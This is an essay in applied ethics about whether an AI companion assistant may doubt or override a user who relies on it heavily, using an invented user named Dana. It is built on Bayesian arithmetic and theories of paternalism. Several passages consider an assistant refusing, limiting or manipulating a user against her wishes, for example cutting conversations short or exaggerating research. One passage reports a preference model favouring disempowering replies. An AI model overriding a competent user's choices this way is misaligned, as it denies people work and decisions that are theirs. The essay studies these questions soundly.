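The assistant also can't see her life outside the chat, and there is some evidence about how much this matters. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether three open models could detect the 14 signs of overreliance in their taxonomy. For 12 of the signs, at least one set-up did reasonably well. For emotional deference, in which a user lets the AI settle an emotionally important question, the best set-up scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that are correct.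 No set-up found any cases of the other two signs, which were users saying they don't need to talk to other people and users returning to the AI compulsively. Both were very rare in the transcripts, so there were few cases to detect. But human coders also agreed less about compulsive return than about any other sign.

So the assistant's inferences from Dana's requests for decisions deserve more trust than its inferences from her silence about her friends. Even the requests can mislead, because the assistant can't hear her tone of voice and doesn't know her reasons. She may have already chosen between two job offers when she asked it to pick one, and wanted to see whether its answer disappointed her. And if the assistant had often ended its replies by offering to decide for her, those offers would partly explain why her requests increased.

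### The developer's interests

The company that builds an assistant also shapes how it draws these inferences, and it earns more when people keep coming back. It trains its models partly on what people approve of. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave the higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower the user. The commercial incentive and the training on approval both favour taking Dana at her word.

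Legal risk, however, gives AI companies a reason to prefer a false alarm to a missed case. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) cites news reports of seven lawsuits against OpenAI in 2025, which claimed that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and delusions.

The two pressures may not cancel out. An assistant could never question a cheerful subscriber whose reliance is getting worse, yet repeatedly question a grieving one whose reliance is helping. An interested party can still be right, as a surgeon paid per operation may be right that a patient needs one. But such patients often want a second opinion, and another copy of the same assistant can't give Dana one, because it would probably repeat any mistake the first copy made.

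The same is true across users. A friend who misreads Dana's silence is wrong about one person, but an assistant that takes silence about friends as a sign of isolation will be wrong about everyone who prefers not to discuss their friends.

### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how to combine an inference with a user's word. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 5% of users have an unhealthy reliance, and a warning pattern such as Dana's appears in 80% of unhealthy cases and 10% of healthy ones. Suppose also that 60% of unhealthy users and 95% of healthy users say "it's good for me". These rates give the following figures for 20,000 users.

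| | Unhealthy | Healthy | Share unhealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 19,000 | 5% |
| Show the warning pattern | 800 | 1,900 | about 30% |
| Show the pattern and say "it's good for me" | 480 | 1,805 | about 21% |

The pattern is eight times as common among unhealthy users as among healthy ones, but healthy users outnumber unhealthy ones 19 to 1, so most people who show it are healthy. An assistant that concluded from the pattern that Dana's reliance was unhealthy would have about a 70% chance of being wrong.

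Her word then lowers the figure from 30% to 21%. The drop is small because most people in both groups say what she said. If both groups said it equally often, the figure would stay at 30%, and her statement would carry no information, however sincere she was.

If the base rate is 30% instead of 5%, the probability of a problem is about 77% given the pattern alone, and about 68% given the pattern and her denial. The conversation is the same in both cases, but the higher base rate changes the conclusion from "probably fine" to "probably not fine".

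Nobody knows the right starting figure. Starting from OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment would bring the final answer below 1%, but heightened attachment isn't the same as unhealthy reliance, and Dana isn't a typical user. She talks to an assistant most evenings and asks it about her relationship. Each of these facts puts her in a different group with a different base rate, and the notes don't give enough information to choose between them.

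Published accuracy scores can hide this problem. Nguyen and colleagues tested their detectors on sets with one real case for every four others, and they warn that the scores do not carry over to ordinary use. In their transcripts, emotional deference appeared in fewer than one in a hundred of the users' messages. If a detector found 93% of real cases and wrongly flagged 2% of everything else, about 92% of its alarms would be correct in the test sets, but only about 24% would be correct at the frequency in the transcripts.

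Dana's word can change the estimate much more than it does in the table if she says something more specific. Suppose she answers, "I had lunch with two of them on Saturday, and we're going away in May." If 70% of healthy users who show the pattern could truthfully say something like that, and only 10% of unhealthy users would say it, the estimate falls from 30% to about 6%, roughly where it was before the assistant noticed anything. Her answer supplies the kind of fact that the notes lack. Saying "it's good for me" ten times would not have the same effect, because somebody who says it once is likely to say it again whether or not it is true.

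### Denial as evidence

Asking Dana whether her reliance is unhealthy is useful only if her answer could make the assistant less sure that it is. People with a problem often deny having one, but if the assistant counts her denial as confirmation, just as it would her agreement, no answer she gives could make it less sure.

Under probability theory, Dana's possible answers can't all raise the assistant's estimate. Before Dana answers, the estimate has to equal the average of the estimates the assistant would reach after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. In the example with a 5% base rate, about 85% of users who show the pattern say it is good for them, which lowers the estimate to 21%. The other 15% don't say so, which raises it to 77%. The weighted average is the original 30%. If a denial raised the estimate, some other answer would have to lower it.

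Users' admissions of unhealthy reliance are often much more informative than their denials. In the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied, one woman told her AI companion she was sad to be venting to it because she felt she had nobody else, which few people whose reliance is healthy would say.

In Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which Fricker (2007) examines at length in *Testimonial Injustice*, Tom Robinson faces an accusation he cannot answer. He is a black man on trial in 1930s Alabama for a rape he did not commit. He ran when a white woman grabbed him, and the prosecutor asks why he was scared if he had a clear conscience. The court would have called it assault whether he had pushed her away or stood still. Dana has far less to lose, but an assistant that treats both yes and no as signs of dependence is making the same mistake in reasoning.

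A user's denial of a problem can be evidence of one if unhealthy users deny having a problem more often than healthy users who show the same pattern and hear the same question. Anyone testing this would have to judge people's reliance without using their denials, or the argument would be circular. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes self-deception among the features of emotional dependence, which is a reason to expect unhealthy users to deny that anything is wrong. But healthy users also deny having a problem, because they don't have one.

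This means a plain denial could show little at most. If 95% of healthy users say "it's good for me", then even if every unhealthy user said it too, hearing it would raise the estimated chance that a user is unhealthy only from about 30% to 31%.

Less ordinary denials could be stronger evidence. Dana might defend her evenings at length when nobody had asked about them. If unhealthy users did this three times as often as healthy ones, the estimate would rise from 30% to about 56%, and the assistant would have to worry slightly less about everyone who didn't. Or she might say that she never writes after midnight when the log records eleven such nights this month. A small error would mean little, since people are generally bad at estimating their use, but a large one would be a good reason to doubt her other statements about when she writes.

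### Croce on epistemic authority

So far, epistemic authority has meant being the one most likely to be right. Croce (2018), in *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority*, counts one person as an epistemic authority for another in some area if she is better placed to know about it and is also sensitive to what the other person needs in order to know or understand it. The account adapts Raz's idea that authorities exist to serve the people under them, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski had already extended from action to belief.

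An authority in this sense needn't be an expert. With only a vague knowledge of the main battles, Croce could be an authority on Scottish history for a parent who knows nothing about it. An expert can also fail to be an authority. Croce imagines a distinguished mathematician who advises a student to work through a famous solved problem so that he will really understand it. A week later, having forgotten her advice, she tells him the solution.

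By the first condition, the assistant is an authority for Dana on how often and how late she writes, but not on whether she still sees her friends. The second condition is harder to apply to software. Croce allows that an institution can have the relevant virtues if the people who design its procedures have them and the procedures reflect them. Applying this to an assistant would mean examining its developer's choices, including whether the assistant is designed to try to find out what Dana wants to know. She may want to know how often she has asked it to decide for her, but not want its verdict.

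Croce sets a stricter standard for epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with someone's inquiry without consulting them, for the good of their own knowledge or understanding. An assistant doesn't interfere by merely doubting Dana, but it would if it left out considerations in favour of her evenings to bring her round to its view. To justify interfering, it must work out what would be best for her understanding and weigh that against other reasons, such as the damage to her trust if she found out.

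The interferer must also reach its judgement through competence, not luck. Suppose Dana's reliance is unhealthy only because the late nights are wearing her out, and she sees her friends every Saturday. An assistant that inferred the problem because she never mentioned them would be right only by luck. Croce adds that an institution that interferes with thousands of people will find the standard harder to meet than one person dealing with another, since it has to weigh the reasons for so many people at once. Most assistants would have to meet the standard for far more people than such an institution.

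### Testimonial injustice

Doubting someone can be unjust as well as mistaken. Fricker argues that a hearer should give a speaker as much credibility as the evidence of the speaker's truthfulness supports. In her central case of testimonial injustice, the hearer gives less because of prejudice about the speaker's social identity. In *To Kill a Mockingbird*, for example, the jury disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is black, although his lawyer has shown that he could not have caused the woman's injuries.

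Fricker does not count honest mistakes as injustice. She imagines an ethicist who looks up a man she has met, finds him listed under medical sciences, and gives little weight to his views on moral philosophy. He turns out to be a medical ethicist. In Fricker's view, the woman has misjudged him but done him no injustice, even if her search was careless.

If the assistant doubts Dana only because her friends have vanished from the notes, it is at worst in the ethicist's position. The case is different if the doubt depends on the kind of person she is. An assistant might give the same sentence less weight if it came from a young woman rather than a middle-aged man, or from anyone who had once mentioned an antidepressant. Software could be prejudiced in this way without any ill will. Fricker holds that stereotypes can distort judgements of credibility even when nobody involved believes them,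 and a model trained on what people have written could easily pick them up.

There may also be a prejudice against heavy chatbot users. Fricker discusses a conference where scientists dismissed whatever philosophers of science said, simply because philosophers had said it. She calls this kind of injustice incidental because the prejudice, unlike racism, does not affect other parts of its victims' lives. An assistant that assumed its nightly users must be lonely and in denial would treat Dana in a similar way every evening.

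Medicine has a close parallel in the software that American doctors use to score patients' risk of misusing opioids, which Pozzi (2023) discusses in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*. In 2020, a hospital discharged a woman named Kathryn while she was still seriously unwell, and pharmacies refused to serve her, largely because of her score. She had never misused drugs, but saying so did not change the score. Pozzi objects that the scores rest on correlations across a population, which don't by themselves justify a conclusion about one patient. A second doctor might correct a prejudiced colleague, but every doctor sees the same score, and patients have almost no way to challenge it, a situation Pozzi calls a "contestability vacuum".

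Burns, in *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, replies that almost all of these criticisms apply to doctors too. Nobody can inspect a doctor's biases on a given afternoon, whereas researchers can test a well-built system, correct it and hold it to one standard for everyone. Burns concedes that the current opioid scores may fall short of this. The reply is good but limited. An assistant could prove less prejudiced than Dana's sister, and tests could show it. But someone has to run those tests, and tests that help researchers find a bias across thousands of users may do little for one user with a wrong entry in her notes.

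*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) proposes the condition that users should be able to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of what a system tells them. If Dana could read the notes, she could point out that the friend who disappeared from them in March had moved to Canada. That would be fairer to her and make the inference more accurate.

### Discounting by track record

Fricker's principle that credibility should match the evidence can mean giving someone's word less credibility as well as more. Psychiatrists have debated how this applies to their patients. In that debate, *What does epistemic justice add to good clinical practice?* quotes critics who say that a psychiatric diagnosis, unlike race, is often relevant to how reliable someone is. It accepts this and agrees that some scepticism is warranted. Pozzi likewise allows doctors to disregard a patient's word when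 they have valid reasons to distrust it.

A reason to doubt one of a person's statements can lead others to doubt all of them. *Epistemic Injustice Should Matter to Psychiatrists* (2023), a letter in the same debate, discusses a patient known as J.N., whose clinicians relied on her husband's word and wrongly took her fears about his fidelity for a delusion. Critics in the debate wondered whether this was more than a simple mistake, while the letter points to the imbalance of power and the prejudices that may have contributed to it. On either reading, the clinicians doubted J.N. and put too much trust in her husband, who also had an interest in the matter.

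A user's track record justifies doubting only the kinds of claims it covers. If Dana has said on four Sundays that she would take the week off from the assistant, and each time was back by Tuesday, the assistant has good reason to doubt her when she says it a fifth time. But those broken plans give it no new reason to doubt her when she says that the conversations calm her down or that she had lunch with friends on Saturday.

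The assistant's conclusions about users need a track record too. Its message counts are easy to check, but its conclusions about whether someone is worse off are hard to check. Somebody would have to follow up with the users it thought were worse off and use information from outside the chat to see how often it was right. Without such results, a pattern in the notes is a reason to ask Dana about her friends, and if she gives a specific and plausible answer, the assistant should normally believe her.

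## Why might users have the right to decide even when they are mistaken?

Suppose the assistant could settle every doubt about its inference. Dana's friends confirm that she has stopped calling them, her sister says she used to be happier, and nobody who knows her well thinks the evenings are good for her. Dana still wants to carry on. According to the sovereignty view, the decision would still be hers, because competent adults have a right to govern their own lives even when they choose badly. Many of the usual reasons for leaving people alone can't support that conclusion, because they assume the person is probably right.

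### Mill and Feinberg

Mill's *On Liberty* contains the best-known statement of the view. Mill held that society may compel a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and that "his own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". He wrote that "the individual is sovereign" over his own body and mind.

Mill said he would not defend this claim by appealing to abstract rights, and he treated utility as the final test. So he had to show that people's lives go better when others let them decide. He argued partly that people know their own circumstances best. He also argued that people develop their judgement by using it, as they do their muscles, so even a foolish choice gives them useful practice.

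If Dana is certainly wrong, the argument from self-knowledge doesn't support her. The argument about exercise still partly applies, because she uses her judgement even when she decides badly. But it also counts against her reliance, because she now asks the assistant to make decisions she used to make herself. Overriding her would take away one decision, while her reliance may be taking away several a week. Someone who cared only about Dana exercising her judgement might well want to cut off her access to the assistant.

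Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, distinguished four ways in which a person's right to decide could be related to her good:

- The right comes entirely from the good, so people may decide for themselves only as far as this benefits them.
- The right and the good never conflict, because interference always costs a person more than it saves her.
- The right is basic, and holds even when using it will hurt the person.
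- The right and the good matter equally, and one has to weigh them case by case.

Feinberg thought the claim that there is no conflict must have appealed to Mill, since it would have let him be a utilitarian while rejecting all paternalism. But Mill had shown only that interference always does some harm, not that it always does more harm than good. Mill also conceded that others may stop a man from selling himself into slavery.

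Feinberg himself preferred to treat the right as basic. A person's life "belongs to him and to no one else", and for that reason alone he must be the one to decide what to do with it. This argument doesn't depend on how well people choose, so proof that Dana is choosing badly doesn't weaken it. But it gives people who don't already find it convincing little reason to accept it. Feinberg admitted that he could not prove the doctrine, and hoped it would match attitudes his readers already held, particularly towards themselves. The idea still has defenders, including Gutmann (2022), whose *Liberalism and (how to avoid) paternalism* presents the liberal tradition since Kant as protecting autonomy through rights that express a person's sovereignty over herself.

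### What a person is sovereign over

Feinberg modelled personal sovereignty on a nation's exclusive right to govern its own territory. A single foreign fishing boat in a country's waters infringes its sovereignty, as would a squadron of jets over its capital, although the jets are more serious. Similarly, if Dana's evenings fall within her sovereignty, a developer that locked her out for ten minutes for her own good would infringe it, as would one that deleted her account.

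This makes the view very demanding about small things, such as seat belt laws. Feinberg advised liberals who could live with such laws to draw the boundary of sovereignty around only the important decisions, rather than call the laws minor infringements, because sovereignty doesn't come in degrees. He was confident that the boundary included a person's body, privacy and property, and choices such as what career to enter and whom to marry.

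Dana's decision to confide in an assistant about her partner probably falls inside the boundary, since Feinberg also included decisions about disclosing personal information. A reminder of the time after an hour's conversation may well fall outside it, and many cases between these two are open to dispute.

Feinberg concluded that the case for sovereignty is stronger for persons than for nations, in reply to the objection that nations have used their sovereignty to do terrible things. He argued that outsiders may sometimes step in to protect the people who make up a nation, because those people have rights of their own. The desires, organs and limbs that make up a person have no rights for outsiders to protect.

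### Shiffrin on substituted judgement

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin's influential definition of trespassing on someone's domain, which Groll (2018) quotes in *Paternalism and Rights*, has four conditions. First, one person's act or failure to act aims to affect another person or that person's sphere of legitimate agency. Second, the conduct substitutes the first person's judgement or agency for the other's. Third, it concerns the other person's own interests or other matters legitimately under that person's control. Fourth, the first person does this because she thinks her own judgement or agency is in some respect better.

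Unlike most definitions of paternalism, Shiffrin's does not require acting for the other person's good. Suppose Dana writes a clumsy apology to her sister and asks the assistant to correct the spelling. The assistant rewrites it all because it can write a better apology than she can, and because her sister deserves a good one. This is paternalistic by Shiffrin's definition, since the apology was Dana's to make.

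Being right is also a weak defence under this definition, because a doctor who says she knew better only confirms that she meets its last condition.

To apply the definition, we have to know which matters are legitimately under a person's control, and Shiffrin accepts that a full account would need a theory of people's rights over their own lives. Gerald Dworkin prefers to define paternalism without moral terms where possible. If paternalism is defined as a kind of wrong, people who disagree about whether a company may limit what Dana does in the evenings will also disagree about whether the limit is paternalistic.

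### Eleanor and Zella

In his earlier paper on Bob and Carl, Groll compares two explanations of why paternalism is sometimes wrong. According to the authority account, it is wrong because the other person was entitled to decide the matter. This explains why Bob's doctor wrongs him, while the surrogate who decides for Carl does nothing wrong.

Groll then tests the account on the case of Eleanor, who owns a large company and is considering banning trans fats from its cafeteria, purely for her employees' health. When she surveys them, they unanimously oppose the ban, though not for any particularly good reason. She imposes the ban anyway.

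Groll thinks Eleanor acts wrongly. Yet she would have been free to introduce the same ban to save money, or because her conscience forbade her to serve unhealthy food, so the employees can't have a general right to trans fats at work. To explain what Eleanor does wrong, the authority account must include a narrower right to demand that nobody make decisions for them solely for their own good. Since Carl has no such right, the account must limit it to people whose wills are intact, meaning roughly that they are competent.

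Zella also owns a large company. Her employees petition her to ban trans fats because the ban would be good for them. She is persuaded and introduces it. She doesn't believe that she needs their permission, and she gives their wishes weight only as part of what is good for them. Bob's doctor treated Bob's refusal the same way in the version that upset him. But hardly anyone would say that Zella wrongs her employees.

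This is awkward for the authority account because both groups of employees are equally competent. If competence gives people authority over their own good, Zella disregards that authority just as Eleanor does, and if it doesn't, neither has done anything wrong. One could reply that Zella's ban is fine but her attitude as a sort of benevolent overseer is not. Groll would rather keep the original verdicts.

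He therefore favours the sound judgement account, on which paternalism is wrong when someone sets aside a competent person's will partly because she believes the person is likely to fail to exercise a capacity for sound judgement. Eleanor believes this about her employees. Zella doesn't, because she thinks they are right. Carl's surrogate doesn't either, because Carl lacks the capacity and so isn't failing to exercise it.

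But Eleanor's belief may well be true, and so may the assistant's belief about Dana. Groll asks why it should be wrong to intervene when someone really is about to choose badly, calls this a hard question and leaves it open. So the sound judgement account describes Eleanor's attitude well but doesn't explain what is wrong with it when she is correct. By 2018, Groll was more or less convinced by other philosophers' criticisms of the idea that a disrespectful motive is what makes paternalism wrong.

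### One policy for every user

A developer that sets one policy for all its users is much like the two employers. Suppose it limits personal conversations to an hour a night, and Dana sees the same message whatever the reason for the limit. If the developer sets the limit for users' own good after they have told it not to, it is like Eleanor. If they asked for the limit, it is like Zella. If it sets the limit because it needs to cut computing costs, it isn't acting paternalistically.

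Motives are usually mixed. A developer may worry both about its users and about being sued by them. Groll suggests that Eleanor would still be acting paternalistically if concern for her employees would have been enough on its own to move her. He is less inclined to say so if that concern was necessary but not sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the related puzzle of a legislature that passes a law for paternalistic reasons when other reasons would have justified it.

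Groll's employees are also unanimous, which millions of users never will be. Suppose 70% of users ask for the limit and 30% object. The developer might impose it on everyone because it thinks the objectors are wrong about what is good for them, in which case it would treat them as Eleanor treats her employees. Or it might do so only because it has no other way to give the majority what they asked for. That could be unfair to the minority, but it wouldn't be paternalistic.

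A cafeteria with one fryer might have an excuse for making the same choice for everyone, but a software company seldom does, since it can add a setting that each user turns on or off.

### Which right does paternalism infringe?

In *Paternalism and Rights*, Groll returns to the idea that paternalism is wrong because it violates a right. He imagines Fatima, who loves loud concerts, ignores her doctors' advice to wear earplugs, and may lose her hearing within a year. If her friend Rob hid her car keys to keep her away from a concert, he would violate her property rights. But suppose she can only get there in Rob's car, and he hides his own keys. She has no right to his car, yet many people would still call this paternalistic.

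Groll proposes that Rob violates another right, that of competent people to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good. Anyone else who acts for Fatima's good needs her authorisation, though this can be implicit. Because the right concerns Rob's motive, Groll doesn't have to work out which of Fatima's choices affect only herself. He thinks violating the right always counts against an action, but something else might outweigh it.

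Groll argues that even a right this broad allows birthday presents, because givers normally believe their presents are welcome. Romantic partners give each other wide permission to look after one another, and students authorise a professor to make them hand in drafts for their own good.

Sheintul (2022) finds this unconvincing in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights* (*Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*). In her example, Amy gives her colleague Sam, who likes reading, a book for his birthday. If Amy had infringed a right of his, even permissibly, she would owe him something like an apology, and she clearly doesn't. Sam is also unlikely to have waived the right, because he has said nothing about it and they are only colleagues.

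In Sheintul's next version of the story, Sam tells Amy that he dislikes reading and doesn't want a book, but she gives him one anyway in the hope that he will come to enjoy it. Now she does wrong him, because the decision was his and she ignored it. Sheintul argues that if paternalism always infringes a right, it is a right against other people taking over the legitimate exercise of one's agency, whether by interfering with it, bypassing it or ignoring it. Sheintul takes no position on whether adults have this right.

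The two proposals differ on when the assistant may first suggest, unprompted, that Dana ring a friend. Groll's account requires some reason to think the help is welcome (her habit of asking for advice may be enough). On Sheintul's, the suggestion is fine unless Dana has already said no. Sheintul's view seems closer to how people treat each other, since few of us feel wronged by a single kind suggestion.

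But Sheintul needs an account of which decisions belong to a person, and Groll's proposal was meant to avoid needing one. Her starting list includes health, education, play, intimate relationships and possessions, but it would be hard to complete, as the case of Rob's keys shows. Sheintul thinks Rob takes over a decision about Fatima's hearing that is Fatima's to make. But the car is his, and it isn't obvious why her authority over her hearing should extend to his keys.

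### Respecting a judgement that is wrong

Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, develops an alternative explanation, that paternalism insults a person by intruding on her rational agency. He divides that agency into the powers to recognise some options as worth considering, to choose among them, and to carry out the choice.

A mother who has recovered from alcoholism could interfere with any of these powers to stop her adult son from drinking. She could keep alcohol out of his life so thoroughly that drinking never occurred to him. She could exaggerate its dangers. Or, if he had already decided not to drink, she could hide a hard-drinking friend's invitation to go out. Cholbi considers the first intrusion the worst and the last the mildest, because controlling which options a person sees also controls what he can choose and carry out.

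An assistant could interfere with Dana in the same three ways. If she had decided to stop at midnight and it ended the conversation at 11:50 without telling her why, it would interfere only with how she carried out her own plan. Exaggerating the research on loneliness would be worse, because it would distort the choice itself. Keeping her from learning that she could use an assistant in this way would be the worst of the three.

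Cholbi also addresses the question Groll left open of why it is wrong to distrust Dana's judgement about her evenings if it really is poor. He answers that the power of judgement is by nature fallible, so respecting it only when it works perfectly would not be respecting it at all. He borrows the philosopher Ian Carter's idea that respect involves declining to assess how capable people are as agents, provided they meet a minimum standard of competence. A judge has a similar obligation to set aside hearsay, however convincing it is.

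An assistant with three months of notes has, in a sense, already looked at how well Dana makes decisions. It could believe that she decides badly without letting that belief determine how it treats her, just as judges often hear hearsay and can still refuse to base a ruling on it.

This explains why others still owe Dana respect even though she is mistaken. But Cholbi thinks a large enough benefit can justify an intrusion, and that the benefit must be larger when the intrusion affects a more central power. That is a strong presumption in Dana's favour, but it is weaker than the sovereignty Feinberg had in mind.

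### Persuading her

Others may still challenge a person who has the right to decide. Mill thought that a person's own good was a good reason to object to his choice, reason with him or plead with him. According to Cholbi, offering someone reasons is normally respectful because it lets her judge them for herself.

Even giving someone reasons can be done badly. Drawing on work by the philosopher George Tsai, Cholbi describes a person who overwhelms someone with reasons while subtly hurrying her towards a decision. An assistant would be doing much the same if, at one in the morning, it listed nine arguments for going to bed and wouldn't continue until the user answered.

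Suppose the developer doubts Dana's ability to manage her own use, so it offers her a free month if she takes a week off. The offer gives her a reason to take the week off that has nothing to do with whether the break would be good for her. Cholbi counts such incentives as paternalistic, although they may still be justified.

### Refusing and demanding

Bob may refuse surgery, but he can't demand it. Feinberg makes the same distinction when he says that sovereignty over one's body includes a right to have an operation if the surgeon is willing. The state infringes the patient's sovereignty when it forbids such an operation as imprudent, but a patient whose surgeon would rather not operate has to find another one.

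The same distinction applies to assistants. A government that banned long personal conversations with them for users' own good would prevent a willing company from offering them to Dana, whereas a developer that stopped offering them would only be declining to supply them itself. Dana's right to decide how to spend her evenings doesn't oblige any company to provide these conversations.

On the authority account, though, Groll points out that Bob can demand that his doctor not refuse to operate purely because of what she thinks is good for him. If so, Dana could complain on these grounds about a company that ended late-night conversations solely because it thought she would be better off, but not about one that ended them to save money. Groll suspects that Feinberg would disagree. Rob doesn't limit Fatima's liberty by keeping his own keys, so Feinberg would probably say that Rob hasn't interfered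 with her at all.

Even if Groll is right about this, a company could often avoid the charge of paternalism. He concedes that Rob may not be acting paternalistically, or not straightforwardly, if his main concern is to have no part in Fatima's deafness. A company could say, sincerely, that it doesn't want to earn money from something that harms people. That reason is about its own conduct, and Dana can't easily find out whether it is the real one.

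### Partners, children and colleagues

One objection is that Dana's reliance affects other people too. Her partner spends less time with her, and her colleagues have to live with decisions she has handed to the assistant.

Mill and Feinberg both accepted that almost everything people do affects someone else. They distinguished choices that directly affect other people's interests from choices that do so only remotely. Feinberg's example is a hard-working bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor every evening and gets up fresh for work. He could have spent the time improving himself, he makes his colleagues sad on his behalf, and he is a bad example to anyone who knows of his habits. For Feinberg, none of this takes the drinking outside the man's own domain. He adds that a country would not be justified in invading another for making its neighbours sad.

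But Feinberg specifies that the bachelor has no family, and Dana has a partner. If she had a small child who went without supper while she talked to the assistant, her choice would directly affect the child, and her sovereignty would not cover it. Her partner's disappointment is a harder case, because two people who live together owe each other some time and attention, though presumably not every evening.

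When Dana's reliance on AI directly affects other people, the effect justifies stepping in for their sake, not for hers, but it doesn't settle who may step in. Her partner can complain to her, and her employer can make rules about using AI at work. An assistant would need some authority to enforce her partner's claims on her time, and noticing that her partner was unhappy wouldn't give it that authority.

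### Reasons that the person accepts

Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, objects to how absolute anti-paternalism handles reasons. On his reading of Feinberg, when a competent adult acts voluntarily, her own good becomes invalid as a reason for limiting her liberty, meaning that it counts for nothing rather than being outweighed.

In Grill's example, a woman is about to attempt a dangerous stunt. Others have a strong reason to respect her liberty, a slightly weaker reason to protect a passer-by, and a fairly weak reason to protect her health. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her liberty counts for 10, the passer-by for 8 and her health for 3. The two reasons for stopping her add up to 11, so others should stop her. If her health counts for nothing, the total is 8 and they should let her go ahead.

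The woman may agree that her health is worth 3, and even that it is a valid reason for stopping her. Perhaps she objects only because she thinks the passer-by is worth 5. Anti-paternalists would then be disregarding a reason she herself accepts in order to respect her autonomy.

A defender of sovereignty can reply that accepting a reason is different from authorising others to act on it. A country might admit that its railways would run better under foreign management without agreeing to let foreigners manage them. This reply works well if the woman accepts her health only as a reason for her own decision, but less well if she grants that other people may consider it too, since it is then hard to see whose authority they would be protecting by ignoring it.

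### The unsafe bridge

Grill also argues that the view lets people come to terrible harm by mistake. In his version of Mill's bridge example, the woman who wants to cross is calm, intelligent and well informed about the bridge's general condition, and she wants to live. But she has wrongly concluded that it will hold, and others who have studied it more thoroughly are sure that it won't. Since her choice is about as voluntary as choices get, anti-paternalists seem to have to let her cross, which Grill thinks is plainly wrong.

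Mill held that one may turn such a person back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Grill replies that he does want to cross, and that people often want something without wanting its consequences. If Mill's answer were enough, it would also rule out Dana's right to decide, since she presumably doesn't want to end up lonely. Others could then override almost any decision based on a mistake about its consequences.

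Feinberg answered that the more dangerous a choice is, the more voluntary it must be before others have to respect it. This makes the view more reasonable, but it leaves a threshold at which learning one more small fact can turn a person's good from an overwhelming reason to stop her into no reason at all. Grill also asks why adults' liberty should work in a completely different way if it is right to weigh young teenagers' liberty against their good. He advises anti-paternalists to let a person's good count for less and less as her choice becomes more voluntary, although he would prefer them to give up the doctrine.

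The more promising reply is to give up the claim that the right is absolute. As Groll points out, someone can think that paternalism towards competent adults always violates a right but is occasionally justified. People who accept this can pull the woman off the bridge and admit that they have overridden her. But they can no longer agree with Feinberg that only sovereignty can be weighed against sovereignty.

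This concession would make little difference in Dana's case. The woman on the bridge may be seconds from death, with no time for anyone to show her the calculations. Dana has been talking to the assistant for three months, the harm to her is gradual and perhaps reversible, and the assistant could tell her this evening what it has noticed.

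## When is a user's choice too impaired or too manipulated to be binding?

Suppose the assistant tells Dana what it has noticed, and she carries on as before. Her right to decide protects that choice only if it is really hers. Most defenders of sovereignty require the person to be competent, to know roughly what she is choosing, and to choose voluntarily enough. Without these requirements, they would have to stand by while a delirious man climbed out of a window. But anyone who wants to overrule Dana can easily use the same requirements against her, by agreeing that she has the right to decide and then denying that she has really decided.

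### Feinberg's soft paternalism

Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, argued that a person's nonvoluntary choices are "just as alien to him as the choices of someone else". If a man sprinkles arsenic on his eggs because he thinks it is salt, he hasn't chosen to poison himself, so knocking the fork out of his hand doesn't override his choice. As with the man at the damaged bridge, others may also briefly restrain someone to check whether his choice is voluntary. A policeman who sees a man about to chop off his own hand may stop him, because hardly anyone does this voluntarily. The policeman may then check only whether the choice is the man's own, not whether it is wise.

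Feinberg imagined three conversations in which a doctor refuses to prescribe a drug because it will harm the patient. In the first, the patient insists that the drug is harmless. He would be taking it out of ignorance of a medical fact, so the state may back the doctor. In the second, he replies that he wants to harm himself, which is so odd that others may presume something is wrong with him until he shows otherwise. In the third, he accepts the risk because he expects the pleasure to be worth it. If the risks are like those of smoking, Feinberg thought, the state should keep confronting people with the medical facts and might even tax the habit, but it should not ban it.

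If Dana is losing friends because of the evenings but says she isn't, she is like the patient who is wrong about the drug. She is like the smoker if she says she would rather have the evenings than the friends. The doctor knows pharmacology, but the assistant has only a pattern in its notes, so it has much less reason to treat her disagreement as ignorance.

A mistake doesn't always make a choice nonvoluntary. In *Voluntariness and Assumptions of Risk*, a chapter of *Harm to Self*, Feinberg pointed out that if every false belief about consequences made a choice nonvoluntary, nobody who lost a bet would have gambled voluntarily. He also distinguished choosing in ignorance from choosing because of ignorance. If Dana would carry on even after learning that her friends feel neglected, her ignorance doesn't make the choice any less hers. The easiest way to find out whether she would carry on is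 to tell her.

### How voluntary is voluntary enough?

Feinberg listed everything that might make a choice less than perfectly voluntary, including coercion, manipulation, ignorance, impulse, fatigue, strong emotion, pain and shortage of time. Hardly any choice is free of all of these. If a voluntary choice had to be, nobody with a headache could voluntarily take an aspirin, and Dana, who writes to the assistant at the end of a working day, would be too tired to choose voluntarily most nights.

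He therefore required a choice to be more voluntary the more dangerous it was and the harder the harm would be to undo. If someone is about to spread cherry jam on his toast thinking it is strawberry, a friend might mention it but shouldn't take the knife away. A fairly ordinary level of voluntariness is enough for how Dana spends her evenings, since she could stop next week and ring her friends. Her choice would need to be more voluntary if she were about to stop taking heart medication because of something the assistant had written.

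According to Feinberg, others may not require Dana's choice to be more voluntary merely because they think a chat with an assistant is a poor reason to risk a friendship. That would replace her view of what is worthwhile with theirs. But if she is taking the risk only to get to sleep, and doesn't know of a safer way to do that, her choice is less voluntary until someone tells her about it. If she then still prefers the assistant, they must let her go ahead.

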